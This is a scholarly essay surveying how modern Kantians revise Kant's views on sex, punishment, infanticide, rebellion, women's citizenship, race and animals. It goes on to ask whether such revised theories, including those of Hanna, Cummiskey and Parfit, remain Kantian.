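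In *Kantian Ethics*, Wood shares Kant's concern about sexual relations in which one person degrades or exploits another, but does not accept Kant's condemnation of homosexuality and masturbation. The concern is most convincing where one partner depends on the other for money or protection. It gives no reason to object to masturbation, which uses no other person, or to treat gay couples differently from straight ones.

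In *A Kantian Conception of Rightful Sexual Relations*, Varden (2021) starts from the innate right to freedom, on which Kant bases justice. She therefore finds it "most surprising" that he relies on a distinction between natural and unnatural sex. She argues that same-sex couples have the same right as other couples to establish a home together under the law. She also holds that consenting adults may legally trade sexual services, provided public institutions keep the trade compatible with everyone's freedom. These conclusions concern right, so Varden could hold them and still think that buying sex is a failure of respect.

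Other scholars think more of Kant's theory of marriage is worth keeping. *Kant on Marriage* puts equality at the centre of the theory, though this has to be reconciled with Kant's acceptance of husbands' authority over their wives.

Dropping the natural-purpose premise can also make a Kantian stricter than Kant. Kant lists a wife who feels no desire for sex among the cases in which sex within marriage might conflict with nature's purpose (6:426). Soble points out that she could still become pregnant, so her reluctance has nothing to do with procreation, and that the obvious objection to a husband who insists is that he uses her merely as a means. Kant does not raise that objection, and his permissive law seems to allow the husband's conduct too.

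## Punishment, rebellion and who counts as an equal

In his political philosophy, Kant holds that the state must execute murderers and that its subjects may never rebel. He denies women and servants the vote, thinks we have no direct duties to animals, and for most of his career ranked the human races. Modern Kantians reject the racial ranking and the exclusion of women. They disagree more about punishment, rebellion and animals.

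### The last murderer

Kant imagines that the people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Before they leave, he says, they must execute the last murderer in their prison, so that he gets what his deeds deserve and they do not share his guilt by letting him off (6:333). Ataner's *Kant on Capital Punishment and Suicide* quotes Kant as saying that "there is no substitute that will satisfy justice", because even the most wretched life is nothing like death.

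According to Wood, Kant accepts three claims about punishment, any one of which makes someone a retributivist: wrongdoers inherently deserve to suffer, their wrongdoing is a direct reason to punish them whether or not anyone benefits, and the punishment must equal the crime. Sharon Byrd and Thomas Hill offer a milder reading, in which the state threatens punishment to deter crime and retribution governs only how courts treat people who have broken the law. Wood replies that Kant also asserts retributivism when discussing morality or religion in general, not only when advising judges.

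Wood doubts that the rest of Kant's philosophy supports these claims. Kant calls the law of punishment a categorical imperative (6:331) but never shows how it follows from his principle of right. In his lectures he even says that reason cannot prove the link between moral badness and suffering (27:552). Fichte complained that this imperative was inscrutable.

Kant's theory of right suggests a better justification for punishment. The state may use force to stop people from interfering with each other's freedom, and threatening criminals with punishment serves this purpose. The state has to carry out its threats if people are to believe them. But this gives the state no reason to kill a murderer if prison would protect people equally well, and the islanders no reason to kill theirs. Wood admits that Kantians would lose something by giving up retributivism, and he finds its most attractive part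 to be the idea that punishment should be proportionate to the crime. Kantians could keep that idea as a limit, so that the state may not punish a thief as harshly as a murderer, however many thefts this would prevent.

Yost (2010), in *Kant's Justification of the Death Penalty Reconsidered*, argues that Kant's case for execution succeeds on Kant's own terms.

1. People who cannot avoid each other must set up legal institutions, because nobody's outer freedom is secure without them.
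2. Laws control behaviour through punishment, so the state must punish crimes.
3. Making the punishment the same in kind as the crime leaves judges the least room for irrelevant considerations. This matters more as crimes get worse.
4. Murder is one of the worst crimes, because it permanently ends the victim's freedom.
5. So the state must execute murderers, unless execution is impermissible in itself, as raping a rapist would be.

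Yost then answers two objections. The first is that execution violates a right to life. Yost replies that, for Kant, our existence as moral beings has absolute value but life itself does not, and we must sometimes give up our lives rather than do wrong.

The second objection is that execution violates the murderer's dignity. Yost replies that an honourable murderer would choose execution. Kant says that an honourable man would prefer death to a life of convict labour, while a scoundrel would prefer the labour (6:333). His example concerns rebels, but Yost applies it to murder. A murderer has treated another person's freedom as worth nothing and knows that he could do so again. Yost thinks an honourable person would find it intolerable to live with that knowledge, so the state respects the murderer by executing him.

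This shows at most that an honourable murderer might accept execution. He might equally want to live because he thinks he owes his victim's family whatever he can earn. Kant holds that a criminal never loses his innate personality (6:331), so the murderer still has a dignity that we can respect by letting him live. The third step is also weak, because even if execution matches murder more exactly than prison does, a court that may have convicted the wrong person has good reason to prefer a punishment it can stop.

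Yost's argument does not clearly cover the island either. He bases the duty to punish on the freedom that law secures. This explains why Kant lets a state spare murderers when there are so many that executing them all would destroy it (6:334). But a society about to dissolve has no future freedom to secure. A defender could reply that the law would have protected people less well if murderers had expected to go free at the end, but this appeals to deterrence, and Kant did not want the murderer's death to depend on that.

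Yost himself believes that capital punishment is unjust. According to a review of his later book *Against Capital Punishment*, he rejects the usual argument that execution attacks the murderer's dignity, because that argument implies that we would wrong even Hitler by sentencing him to death. He objects instead that execution is irrevocable. In *The Impermissibility of Execution* (2023), he argues that legal institutions must try to correct their mistakes and compensate the people they wrongly punish, which they cannot do for the dead. A court cannot give an innocent prisoner back twenty years either, but it can at least release and compensate him. Because this argument depends on the fallibility of courts, someone could accept it and still think that murderers deserve to die.

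Merle (2000) departs further from Kant in *A Kantian critique of Kant's theory of punishment*. He thinks Kant's theory of punishment conflicts with Kant's own concept of law, and that the state should punish criminals to reform them and deter them from reoffending.

### A child "outside the law"

At the end of his discussion of punishment, Kant asks whether the state should execute an unmarried mother who kills her newborn child to avoid disgrace. He writes that a child born outside marriage is born outside the law and its protection. The child has stolen into the commonwealth "like contraband merchandise", so the commonwealth can ignore both its existence and its destruction (6:336). Most interpreters think Kant is recommending a lighter sentence for the mother. Annette Baier, a philosopher who preferred Hume's ethics to Kant's, called the reasoning shocking and cruel because it excuses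 the mother by denying that the law has to protect the child.

In *The Quandary of Infanticide in Kant's 'Doctrine of Right'*, Timmermann (2022) argues that Kant is stating an opponent's case when he presents the plea for leniency. Kant says only that mother and child "seem" to be in a state of nature, and he marks off the plea with long dashes. He then asks what the law should be, and answers that unlawful killing must still be punished by death. He blames "barbarous" and undeveloped legislation if people find this unjust (6:336–337). Timmermann identifies the opponent as Beccaria, whom Kant has just attacked. Beccaria had written that people about to lose their honour return briefly to the state of nature.

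Govedarica (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *The Problem of Infanticide in The Metaphysics of Morals*. She and Timmermann point out that the plea contradicts itself. If the mother were in a state of nature, the state could not punish her at all, yet the plea allows some punishment.

The best evidence for their reading is a passage ten pages earlier, where Kant says the state may tax its people to keep abandoned children alive, and suggests taxing wealthy unmarried people (6:326–327). A state that has to feed these children can hardly ignore their killing. But Timmermann points out that Kant seems to have accepted something like the contraband argument in notes from the 1780s, so he must have changed his mind by 1797.

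If Timmermann is right, Kant wants the law to protect the child but also wants the mother who kills it to be executed. Timmermann thinks Kant also wanted to reform the laws that made such mothers desperate. Authorities in German states had fined unmarried mothers, made them confess in church and dragged them through town on carts. Courts had tortured women suspected of infanticide. The Holy Roman Empire recorded 220 to 300 cases a year, and Govedarica reports that infanticide accounted for nearly half of all executions in eighteenth-century Prussia. Reformers proposed confidential maternity wards and better foundling homes, and one wanted to make fathers marry the mothers.

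A modern Kantian can support such reforms without supporting the execution. Varden defends leniency for as long as society treats these women barbarically. Leniency does not require giving the child a lower status, because a mother's fear and isolation can make her less blameworthy even though her child had the same right to live as any other.

### The conscientious revolutionary

Kant holds that a people must put up with even an unbearable abuse of supreme authority (6:320). He argues that a constitution cannot give anyone a right to resist the supreme power, because whoever had that right would then be supreme. If the people and their ruler disagree about whether he has broken the law, only a higher judge could settle it, and there isn't one. Subjects may complain, and their representatives may refuse the government's demands (6:322). Subjects need not obey commands that conflict with inner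 morality (6:371). If a revolution succeeds, they must obey the new government (6:323).

Kant nevertheless admired the French Revolution. He thought the enthusiasm of people watching it from abroad was evidence of a moral disposition in humanity (7:85). He also argued that Louis XVI had handed sovereignty to the people when he asked their representatives to deal with his debts (6:341), so taking power from him would not strictly have been a rebellion. Beck, in *Kant and the Right of Revolution*, quotes an unpublished note in which Kant allows a people to rebel in cases that cannot arise within a civil union, such as the enforcement of a religion. The note is weaker evidence than the prohibition Kant published several times, but it suggests that he saw a limit to the duty to obey.

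Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, defends much of Kant's position. He argues that making, applying and enforcing the law all involve choices. A private person who imposes his choices on everyone else cannot justify why his judgement should bind them when theirs does not bind him. Only a public authority that acts for everybody can. A revolutionary who overthrows such an authority, even to set up a better one, puts her own judgement in its place.

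Like Varden, Ripstein treats Nazi Germany as barbarism rather than a defective state, so he does not conclude that people had to obey it. In his view, people who fight a barbaric regime are trying to create a lawful condition, not rebelling against one. This view is harder to apply to a country that has working courts and elections but enslaves or disenfranchises part of its population.

Korsgaard (2008), in *Taking the Law into Our Own Hands*, agrees with Kant that revolution violates a duty of justice, because only the government can speak for the general will. But she argues that a person with the virtue of justice also makes human rights her own end. This normally gives the person a reason to obey the law, since people can enjoy their rights only in a state. When a state uses the law itself to violate human rights, as South Africa did under apartheid, the same concern for rights leads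 her to oppose the institutions she used to support. She may then feel that she has to protect those rights herself.

Korsgaard does not give this person a right to rebel. As with the lie to the murderer, she thinks a good person may have to fall short of a standard that is still valid. This captures how serious it is to overthrow a government, but it leaves other people without guidance. If the revolutionary has no right to act, the police seem to act rightly when they arrest her, and it is unclear whether her neighbours should hide her. It is also doubtful that Kant's virtue of justice could lead to rebellion. He wants us to respect the law because doing so is right, and to obey it however well or badly it protects human rights.

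In *Obedience, Justice & Progress*, Hoffman rejects Korsgaard's account and defends a limited right to resist. Kant thinks we have a duty to work towards political progress, and he usually expects reform to come from rulers. Hoffman argues that subjects may resist when the constitution restricts or destroys the means of changing it. Under this principle, the neighbours may help. But it may not cover a state where a majority keeps oppressing a minority through procedures that remain open to change.

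Kant also says that a rebel deserves death (6:320), but Yost does not extend his defence of execution to rebels. He argues that a failed rebellion leaves the legal order standing, and that a successful one usually replaces it eventually, sometimes with a better one. The same point weakens Kant's general ban on rebellion. Kant is right that people need a common authority, but he has not shown that replacing a very bad one must leave them less free than keeping it would.

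### Women and servants

Kant calls citizens who may vote "active" and all others "passive". Passive citizens include apprentices, domestic servants, minors and "all women" (6:314). He thinks voters must be independent, meaning that they do not rely on another person's orders or protection for their living. A smith who sells what he makes can therefore vote, but one who goes to work in other people's houses cannot. Passive citizens keep their freedom and equality as human beings, and the laws must allow anyone to work his way up to active status (6:315).

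The argument about servants has some merit, since a master could pressure his servants to vote as he liked. But a secret ballot would largely prevent this. And if servants are at their masters' mercy, they need political power more than other people do. A Kantian who cares about independence should try to secure it for everyone, not deny the vote to those who lack it.

This argument does not explain Kant's exclusion of women, because under it a woman with her own business could vote. He seems to rely instead on a belief about women's abilities. He defends a husband's authority by appealing to the husband's "natural superiority" in promoting the household's common interest (6:279).

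Yet Govedarica finds that Kant told his students that civilisation produces the differences between men and women, such as men courting and women refusing. He also thought girls' education should be built on honour. If society produces the differences between the sexes, it can also change them. Some of Kant's contemporaries saw this, including his friend Theodor von Hippel, who published a book in 1792 calling for women to have the same civil rights as men.

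Interpreters disagree about whether Kant thought women could become active citizens. In "Kant and Women" (2017), Varden argues that Kant includes women when he says anyone must be able to work up to active citizenship. His wording allows this reading, but he never describes how a woman could do it. In a 1993 article, Kleingeld warned against simply replacing "he" with "he or she" when explaining Kant, because this hides that he often had only men in mind.

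More recent work is about what feminists can use from Kant. *Kant on Marriage* finds Kant's view of marriage limited but compatible with some egalitarian goals, and suggests that it might improve women's lives in a liberal state. Pascoe, in *Cosmopolitanism and Colonialism*, is more critical, treating marriage and the family as central to the political order that Kant wanted. If she is right, giving women the vote is a large change to Kant's theory. His independent citizen had time for business and politics partly because his wife and servants ran his household, so a Kantian theory of equal citizenship also has to specify who will do that work.

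### Whether Kant changed his mind about race

In lectures, notes and essays, Kant ranked white people above all others. He wrote in a note that Native Americans and Black people could not govern themselves and so served only as slaves (15:878). In a 1788 essay, he still described both groups as lacking the drive to work.

In "Kant's Second Thoughts on Race" (2007), Kleingeld argues that Kant gave up his racial hierarchy in the 1790s. In *Perpetual Peace* he condemned European conquest and the cruelty of slavery on the Sugar Islands (8:358–359). In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he said that Europeans may settle on the land of herding or hunting peoples only by a contract that does not exploit their ignorance (6:353). Kleingeld thinks that Kant still believed in races as physical types, but that he no longer drew conclusions from them about people's abilities or rights.

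Huaping Lu-Adler rejects this account in *Kant, Race, and Racism* (2023). Someone can oppose slavery and conquest while still believing that some races are inferior, as many abolitionists did. Kant never retracted his ranking of the races, and in 1802 he let a former student publish his lectures on physical geography, which place white people at the top (9:316). Pascoe also disputes that Kant's mature cosmopolitanism involved rejecting his racist views.

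Kleingeld has good evidence that Kant changed his view of what Europeans may do to other peoples. It is weaker evidence that he came to see those peoples as equally capable, and Lu-Adler is right that he could have held one view without the other. The 1802 book does not settle whether he did, because much of its material comes from decades earlier.

Lu-Adler also doubts that Kant's racism contradicted his moral theory. Kant's pure moral philosophy is about rational beings in general, and he treated how far different groups develop their reason as a question for anthropology and geography. The Jamaican philosopher Charles Mills went further and argued that Kant did not regard Black people and Native Americans as full persons. On Mills's reading, Kant never meant the Formula of Humanity to protect everyone equally.

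These claims about what Kant thought do not prevent a modern Kantian from applying the formula to every human being who can set ends, since nothing in Kant's arguments for it mentions race. In this sense his racism can be separated from his basic principle. It is harder to separate from the rest of his work, because his prejudices affected which wrongs he noticed. The Doctrine of Virtue has a section on masturbation but none on racial contempt. Anyone who accepts his list of duties therefore has to ask what to add as well as what to remove.

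### Why we might owe something to animals

Kant thinks we have duties regarding animals but owe these duties to ourselves (6:442–443). He argues that cruelty to animals dulls our sympathy with suffering, and that this sympathy helps us treat people well. He allows us to kill animals quickly and painlessly, and to make them work within their strength. But he condemns painful experiments done merely out of curiosity, and thinks we should be grateful to an old horse or dog for its service.

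These rules are humane for their time, but Kant's reason for them is implausible. If a man could torture a dog without becoming any less kind to people, we would still think he had wronged the dog. Korsgaard tries to explain why in *Fellow Creatures*.

1. When we pursue something because it is good for us, we treat it as worth pursuing, and expect other people to take our good into account.
2. Much of what is good for us, such as food and freedom from pain, is good for us because we are animals and not because we are rational.
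3. So we treat the good of a creature for whom things can go well or badly as something that matters.
4. Other animals are also creatures for whom things can go well or badly.
5. So their good matters too, and we owe it to them to take it into account.

Kant would object that duties come from laws that rational beings make together, and animals cannot help make them. Korsgaard answers that only rational beings can be bound by morality, but the laws they make can also protect beings who cannot make laws, such as infants.

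The third step is the most doubtful. A Kantian could say that my good matters because I am a person, and that my freedom from pain matters only because it is part of a person's good. But when I am in pain and want it to stop, my ability to reason does not seem to be what makes the pain bad. Korsgaard's view fits this better, and it explains why hurting a baby is wrong without appealing to the adult the baby will become. Her conclusion is much more demanding than Kant's, since she thinks we should not raise animals to kill them for food, even painlessly.

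### Mistaken facts and rejected arguments

Modern Kantians give up some of Kant's conclusions because he was wrong about the facts and others because they reject his moral reasoning. Often both reasons apply to the same conclusion.

| Kant's conclusion | Factual claim in dispute | Moral claim in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The state must execute murderers | Courts can identify them reliably enough | Justice demands a death for a death |
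| Nobody may rebel | Rebellion destroys the conditions of freedom | Subjects may never act on their own judgement against the state |
| Women may not vote | Men are naturally better at managing common interests | People who depend on others should not vote |
| White people rank highest | Other races are less capable | Less capable people have a lower standing |
| We owe animals nothing directly | None that matters to Korsgaard's argument | Only beings who can make moral laws have claims on us |

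It is not enough to say that Kant was misinformed about women and other races, because a philosopher who rejects his conclusions about them only on factual grounds would have to accept those conclusions if the facts were different. Even if some group really were worse, on average, at government or science, its members would have the same dignity as everyone else, because Kant bases dignity on the capacity to set ends, not on talent. He would still have no good argument for ruling them without their consent.

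## Whether a revised theory is still Kantian

Many modern Kantians permit lying to the murderer, oppose the death penalty and see nothing wrong with masturbation. They still call themselves Kantians because they think they can reject Kant's verdicts on these questions and keep his theory.

1. The core of Kant's moral theory is the categorical imperative.
2. Particular duties, such as the duty not to lie, are applications of it.
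3. Applying it takes judgement and knowledge of the facts.
4. Kant's judgement was fallible, and some of his factual beliefs were false.
5. So a philosopher can reject one of Kant's verdicts and keep his theory.

Kant accepts the third premise. In the preface to the *Groundwork* he says that moral laws require a power of judgement sharpened by experience, partly to tell where they apply (4:389). His writings on women and race establish the fourth. The first premise is more controversial, because Kant also published a system of duties. Readers who count that system as part of the theory will say that someone who discards half of it has kept only some of Kant's ethics.

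The argument shows only that Kant's verdicts could be wrong. Anyone who rejects a particular verdict still has to find the mistake in it.

### What Kant allows his interpreters

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), while discussing Plato's Ideas, Kant remarks that we often understand an author better than he understood himself, because an author who has not defined a concept precisely enough will sometimes speak against his own intention. Kantians can apply this to Kant. He never defined exactly what it is to use a person merely as a means, so he may have misjudged what his own formula forbids when he condemned masturbation.

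The remark does not justify every revision, because it supports correcting an author only by appeal to his own idea. It also gives less support to revising Kant's view of lying. He defined a lie, considered Constant's example and explained why he would not make an exception, so he is unlikely to have been speaking against his own intention.

Kant's comments on conflicts of duty are more useful to revisers. He says that "a collision of duties and obligations is inconceivable", because two opposite actions cannot both be necessary. But a person may have two grounds of obligation, one of them too weak to create a duty, and then the stronger ground prevails (6:224). A Kantian could say that the householder has one ground for telling the truth and a stronger one for protecting his friend, so his only duty is to lie and he breaks no duty by doing so.

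This assumes that the ban on lying supplies only a ground of obligation, but Kant calls truthfulness an unconditional duty. Timmermann (2013) argues in *Kantian Dilemmas?* that conflicts between grounds arise only among ethical duties. If he is right, the passage cannot soften the duty of right in the essay on lying, though it might soften the ban in the Doctrine of Virtue. Timmermann also finds it hard to say in theory what makes one ground stronger than another.

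### How judgement makes room for exceptions

The universal law test applies to a maxim that someone has already formed, so they must first decide which features of the situation matter. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, illustrates this with an example from Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who doubts that morality rests on general principles. Causing pain is wrong, but it may not be wrong if the pain is a legal punishment for a crime, and it is wrong again if the court convicted the wrong person. Each new fact changes the verdict, and the categorical imperative does not specify which facts to look for.

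Herman answers that we learn "rules of moral salience", by which we notice, for instance, that a remark would humiliate someone or that a question is a threat. These rules do not themselves command or forbid anything, and they vary with culture and education. A householder who has learned them will include the murderer's purpose in his maxim, so the maxim he tests will differ from that of someone who lies for convenience.

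Herman bases these rules on our awareness of ourselves as moral agents, which Kant calls the fact of reason. Vaccarino Bremner objects that Kant seems to have only the Formula of Universal Law in mind when he introduces this idea. The rules may still be a sensible addition to his theory. A review of Herman's *Moral Literacy* describes her as significantly less revisionist than Hill or Korsgaard, partly because she still gives the Formula of Universal Law priority in deliberation.

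O'Neill thinks this emphasis on noticing confuses a spectator's task with an agent's. Someone who notices that a child is being bullied still has to decide whether to step in. Practical judgement concerns an action that does not exist yet, and a principle such as honesty leaves open many ways of acting on it. An agent may therefore find an action that satisfies several principles at once, as Fichte tried to do when he told the householder to defend his friend and refuse to answer. This reduces conflicts between principles, but it does not help when no such action is available. Vaccarino Bremner objects that O'Neill separates noticing from deciding too sharply, since someone who sees bullying where others see teasing already has a reason to intervene.

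Vaccarino Bremner's own proposal draws on the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), where Kant describes a kind of judgement that starts from a particular case and looks for a concept or rule to fit it. She thinks we use it to revise our maxims when we meet a case they do not fit, and that we then test the revised maxims against the moral law. On this view, a householder whose maxim was never to say anything untrue could revise it when he met a murderer, but he would still have to ask whether everyone could act on the new one.

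Other Kantians put the exceptions into the rules. *Moral Construction as a Task* (Hill 2007) tries to use the ideas of human dignity and autonomous law-making to support specific principles that fall between the categorical imperative and particular cases. Lawmakers who respected everyone's dignity and knew that some people would use honest answers to kill could adopt a rule against lying with an exception for lying to such people. Wood also accepts that any moral rule may have exceptions, and he calls it a crude error to infer rigid rules from the very notion of a categorical imperative.

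Robert Hanna gives the most elaborate account of how exceptions work. His *A Theory of Human Dignity, #9* (2021), an instalment of a long essay, ranks moral principles on three levels.

- At the top are the formulas of the categorical imperative, which nobody may ever violate.
- Below them are principles such as "do not lie" and "prevent harm to others", which hold only when other things are equal and can conflict.
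- At the bottom is what a particular person has to do in a particular situation. If she has a duty there at all, she has only one.

When principles on the middle level conflict, Hanna tells us to choose the lesser evil by following the principle most faithful to the categorical imperative in that situation. *A Theory of Human Dignity, #10* applies this to the murderer. Lying to him is still an evil, so the householder should avoid it if he can stop the murderer another way. If he cannot, he must lie, because telling the truth would mean going along with the murderer's plan to treat the friend as a mere thing. He must also take responsibility for the lie.

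Hanna's middle level resembles Ross's theory, in which several basic duties can outweigh one another. In *A Theory of Human Dignity, #7* (2021), Hanna objects that Ross claims to have many basic principles but needs a single scale to determine which one prevails. Hanna uses the categorical imperative as that scale. But honesty and protecting people both seem to express respect for humanity, and Hanna gives no method for measuring which expresses it better. He says the answer is self-evident in the murderer case, but Ross might have said the same.

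### Two lies

A Kantian who lets the householder lie to save his friend's life need not be simply weighing consequences, as a second example shows. Suppose a mob will kill five prisoners unless a court convicts somebody today. A witness could save the prisoners by falsely swearing that an innocent man committed the crime, but the court would hang that man.

The witness's lie would save five lives at the cost of one, while the householder's lie saves one. Someone who only counts lives therefore has a stronger reason to tell the witness's lie. The Kantians find the householder's lie easier to justify. The householder deceives a man who is trying to kill, and deprives no one of anything they are entitled to. The witness uses an innocent man's death to calm a crowd. A lawmaker in Hill's kingdom of ends could reject a rule that let courts do this, and on Wood's view the witness also breaks the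 rule that people may rely on sworn statements.

A consequentialist can condemn the witness too, because people would stop trusting the courts if they found out. That argument is much weaker if the witness can be sure that nobody will find out, but the innocent man has the same objection to being hanged whether or not anyone does.

The example also shows that Hanna's account needs a further premise. He says the householder's lie is consistent with the categorical imperative partly because it stops the murderer from treating the friend as a mere means. The witness's lie would also stop the mob from treating five people that way. To condemn it, Hanna has to add that using someone ourselves is worse than failing to prevent other people from doing so. Most Kantians believe this, but it does not follow from a rule to choose the lesser evil.

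### Whether ordinary opinion does the work

All these methods allow the householder to lie, which is what most people already thought he should do. One may therefore suspect that Kantians start with the verdict they want and then look for a way to derive it from Kant's principles. Timmermann describes how eminent Kantians have tried to make the essay on lying "more acceptable", a phrase he takes from Robert Benton. If a theory changes whenever educated opinion does, we may simply be following that opinion, with the theory adding nothing.

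The American philosopher Schwitzgebel describes a general version of this worry in *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*. On one model of moral philosophy, people hold their views for emotional and social reasons and then use Kant or Aristotle to justify them. He suggests that this would explain why so many European philosophers welcomed the First World War. He also translates the preface to a 1935 volume of *Kant-Studien*, a leading German philosophy journal, in which the editor put the journal at the service of the Nazi "German Revolution" and claimed a connection to "the true spirit of Kantian philosophy". Schwitzgebel thinks this model is too simple, and so is the opposite one, on which reading Kant makes people more humane. But the preface shows that a claim to follow the spirit of Kant needs an argument to support it.

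A follower of Rawls can accept part of the charge, since reflective equilibrium allows us to revise a theory to fit firm judgements about cases. Wood, who rejects that method, can reply that Kant's formulas have independent support. But this reply defends only the formulas, since someone who accepts them on independent grounds could still adjust every application of them to fit popular opinion.

The best reply is that revised Kantian theories often conflict with popular opinion, so the philosophers who hold them are evidently not just adjusting them to fit it. Korsgaard concludes that we should not raise animals for food. Wood holds that a witness should give honest evidence even if it may convict an innocent friend. Velleman and Cholbi object to helping a clear-headed patient die simply to spare her pain.

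We can also check whether a Kantian applies a revision consistently. For example, a philosopher who excuses masturbation by denying that nature's purposes bind us cannot then condemn lying by appealing to the natural purpose of speech. If she does so without a principled reason, she can fairly be accused of choosing premises to fit her conclusions. But if she drops the premise everywhere, she has corrected a mistake in Kant's reasoning and accepted the consequences, including the loss of that argument against lying.

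### Descriptions that pass the test

Another objection is that a Kantian can get any result by choosing how to describe an action. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe concluded that the universal law test is "useless" without rules about which description to use. In an example of hers that Vaccarino Bremner discusses, a man pumps poisoned water into a house full of Nazis. We can truthfully say that he is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants. The first description passes the test, because everyone could move their arms, but the last might fail it.

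Kantians answer that the test applies to the principle the man actually acts on, which includes his purpose. He is pumping to deliver poison, since he would stop or look for more poison if the water turned out to be clean. "Moving my arm" leaves out that purpose, so he cannot choose it as his maxim just because it passes the test.

This reply rules out evasive descriptions but leaves several honest ones. Wood points out, in a passage Vaccarino Bremner quotes, that we can describe someone's intentions accurately in more or less detail. The householder may be lying to save a friend, lying to a murderer, and lying to a man who has hidden his purpose, and all three may be part of his reasoning. Small differences between such maxims can change the result, as the dispute between Korsgaard and Pruss shows.

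Herman's rules of moral salience would narrow the choice by specifying which details matter. But if we learn these rules from our society, they may reflect its prejudices. A slaveholder's upbringing could teach him to notice whether a slave was obedient but not whether she wanted to be free. Kantians therefore need a way to criticise what they have learned to notice. Vaccarino Bremner's account offers one, since new cases can make us revise our maxims, but only if someone recognises that they are new.

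A Kantian can also rely less on the Formula of Universal Law. According to Birondo, Wood considers it the "most provisional" of Kant's formulas and prefers the Formula of Humanity. Under that formula, we judge an act by how the agent treats people, so less depends on the wording of a maxim. The man at the pump is killing the inhabitants, however he describes it. But people who accept the formula can still disagree about whether killing them violates their humanity.

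### Schwitzgebel's argument from Kant's bad applications

Schwitzgebel draws a less forgiving lesson from Kant's mistakes. In a chapter on *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he calls Kant's views on masturbation, homosexuality, organ donation, voting, tyrants and children born outside marriage odious. He adds that for Kant a man possesses his wife, children and servants much as he owns things. If they run away, other people must return them when he demands it, whatever made them leave (6:278, 282–284). On this view, a neighbour could criticise a violent husband but would have to send his wife back to him.

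Schwitzgebel finds the arguments for these views nonsensical, and thinks this should make us suspicious of Kant's more abstract arguments. Readers can spot a bad argument about masturbation by its shocking conclusion, but they might miss an equally bad argument about the foundations of ethics because its conclusion is too abstract to shock them. He gives Kant's claim that the formulas of the categorical imperative are equivalent as one possible example.

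Schwitzgebel anticipates the reply that Kant was a man of his time, and answers that some earlier philosophers, such as Montaigne and the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, have aged better. He also doesn't think we can simply defer to Kant scholars, because people who devote their careers to Kant probably trusted him more than most readers did to begin with, and they have a reason to believe that the effort was worthwhile. He admits that his suspicions about the abstract arguments may well be mistaken.

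His argument is a good reason to read Kant without reverence, but a weaker reason to reject the categorical imperative, because we can examine the arguments for that principle directly. Kant's harsh applications often go wrong because of an extra premise, such as that sex exists for procreation or that men are naturally superior. A Kantian can drop these premises without changing the Formula of Humanity. Von Hippel's support for women's rights also shows that a friend of Kant could avoid at least one of Kant's mistakes.

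One of the listed views may not be Kant's. Schwitzgebel takes the passage about killing children born outside marriage at face value, and elsewhere uses it as an example of how charitable readers explain away what a philosopher wrote. But Timmermann relies on evidence in the text to argue that Kant is only stating an opponent's case, so his reading may be correct even though it makes Kant look better.

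Kant's record is also awkward for his defenders because he knew his own principle as well as anyone and still thought that a runaway wife should go back to her husband. Either he applied the principle carelessly or it gives less guidance than Kantians hope. Kantians can fairly say that people often fail to see what their principles require when it would upset their way of life. But then they should expect to be making similar mistakes themselves, and be less confident in how they apply the principle.

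Schwitzgebel's position on the equivalence of the formulas is better supported. Korsgaard's two-level theory already assumes that two of the formulas can give different answers about whether a lie is permissible. A Kantian who gives up the equivalence can keep both formulas, but has to say which one to follow when they conflict.

### Cummiskey's Kantian consequentialism

If a Kantian can change so much, what can she not change? The American philosopher David Cummiskey tests the limit by accepting Kant's foundations and arguing that Kant's principles lead to consequentialism. In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* (2011), he agrees with Korsgaard that only an account like hers can explain why morality binds us categorically, but asks why the moral law could not have consequentialist content.

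Kant says that a good will is not good because of what it accomplishes (4:394). This seems to rule out a consequentialist version of his theory, but his claim is about what makes a will good, not which actions are right. A person could do her duty for its own sake even if her duty was to bring about the best results. Cummiskey, in *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law*, argues that Kant was attacking a sophisticated form of egoism, on which each person rationally pursues his own pleasure. Arguments against egoism do not refute a theory on which we should promote everyone's good impartially.

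Cummiskey starts from the value of rational nature. He thinks that if every rational being has this value, we should promote the conditions in which rational beings can live and act. Happiness matters too, but the capacity for rational action comes first, so we may not damage some people's capacity to reason just to give others more pleasure. According to the publisher's synopsis of his book *Kantian Consequentialism*, he finds no defensible basis for a categorical ban on sacrificing innocent people. In exceptional cases we may have to sacrifice one person to save a greater number, because each of the others is also a rational being.

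Cummiskey is right that Kant's foundations do not obviously exclude consequentialism. His argument is weakest where it moves from respecting rational nature to promoting as much of it as possible. If dignity has no equivalent, as Kant holds, five people are not worth five times as much as one, and saving five does not make up for killing one.

Cummiskey can ask why, in that case, we should save five drowning people instead of one when we cannot save them all. A Kantian can answer that each of the five has a claim to our help, and that we do not use the one we leave behind. This explains why numbers may matter when we choose whom to rescue but do not justify killing. But this answer relies on a difference between using people and failing to save them, and Cummiskey wants an argument for that difference.

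### Parfit's Kantian contractualism

Parfit reaches a form of consequentialism by revising the Formula of Universal Law. His Kantian Contractualist Formula tells everyone to follow "the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will" (quoted in Setiya 2018, *Wrong-making Reasons*). Kant asks whether the agent could will his own maxim as a law, whereas Parfit asks which principles everyone could will.

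Parfit (2004) thinks Kant's wording fails to condemn racism and exploitation properly. Suppose white people own nearly all the houses in a town, and a white landlord refuses to rent to Black tenants. He might be happy for every landlord to do the same, since he would lose nothing. Under Parfit's formula, the people he turns away must also be able to rationally accept his principle. This improves on Kant's wording and fits his idea of a community whose members all make its laws.

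Parfit then argues that this formula leads to rule consequentialism, the view that we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
2. People can rationally will whatever they have good enough reason to choose.
3. Everyone has an impartial reason to choose the principles that would make things go best.
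4. Nobody has personal reasons strong enough to make this choice irrational.
5. Any very different principles would make things go worse, and some people would have no personal reason to prefer them, so not everyone could rationally choose them.
6. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

The fourth step is demanding for people whom the best principles would harm, and it depends on Parfit's view that a person can rationally give up his life for several strangers. Otsuka (2009), in *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, replies that the people choosing the principles could have decisive reasons to prefer ones that prohibit harming others. If so, a Kantian can accept Parfit's formula but reject his conclusion.

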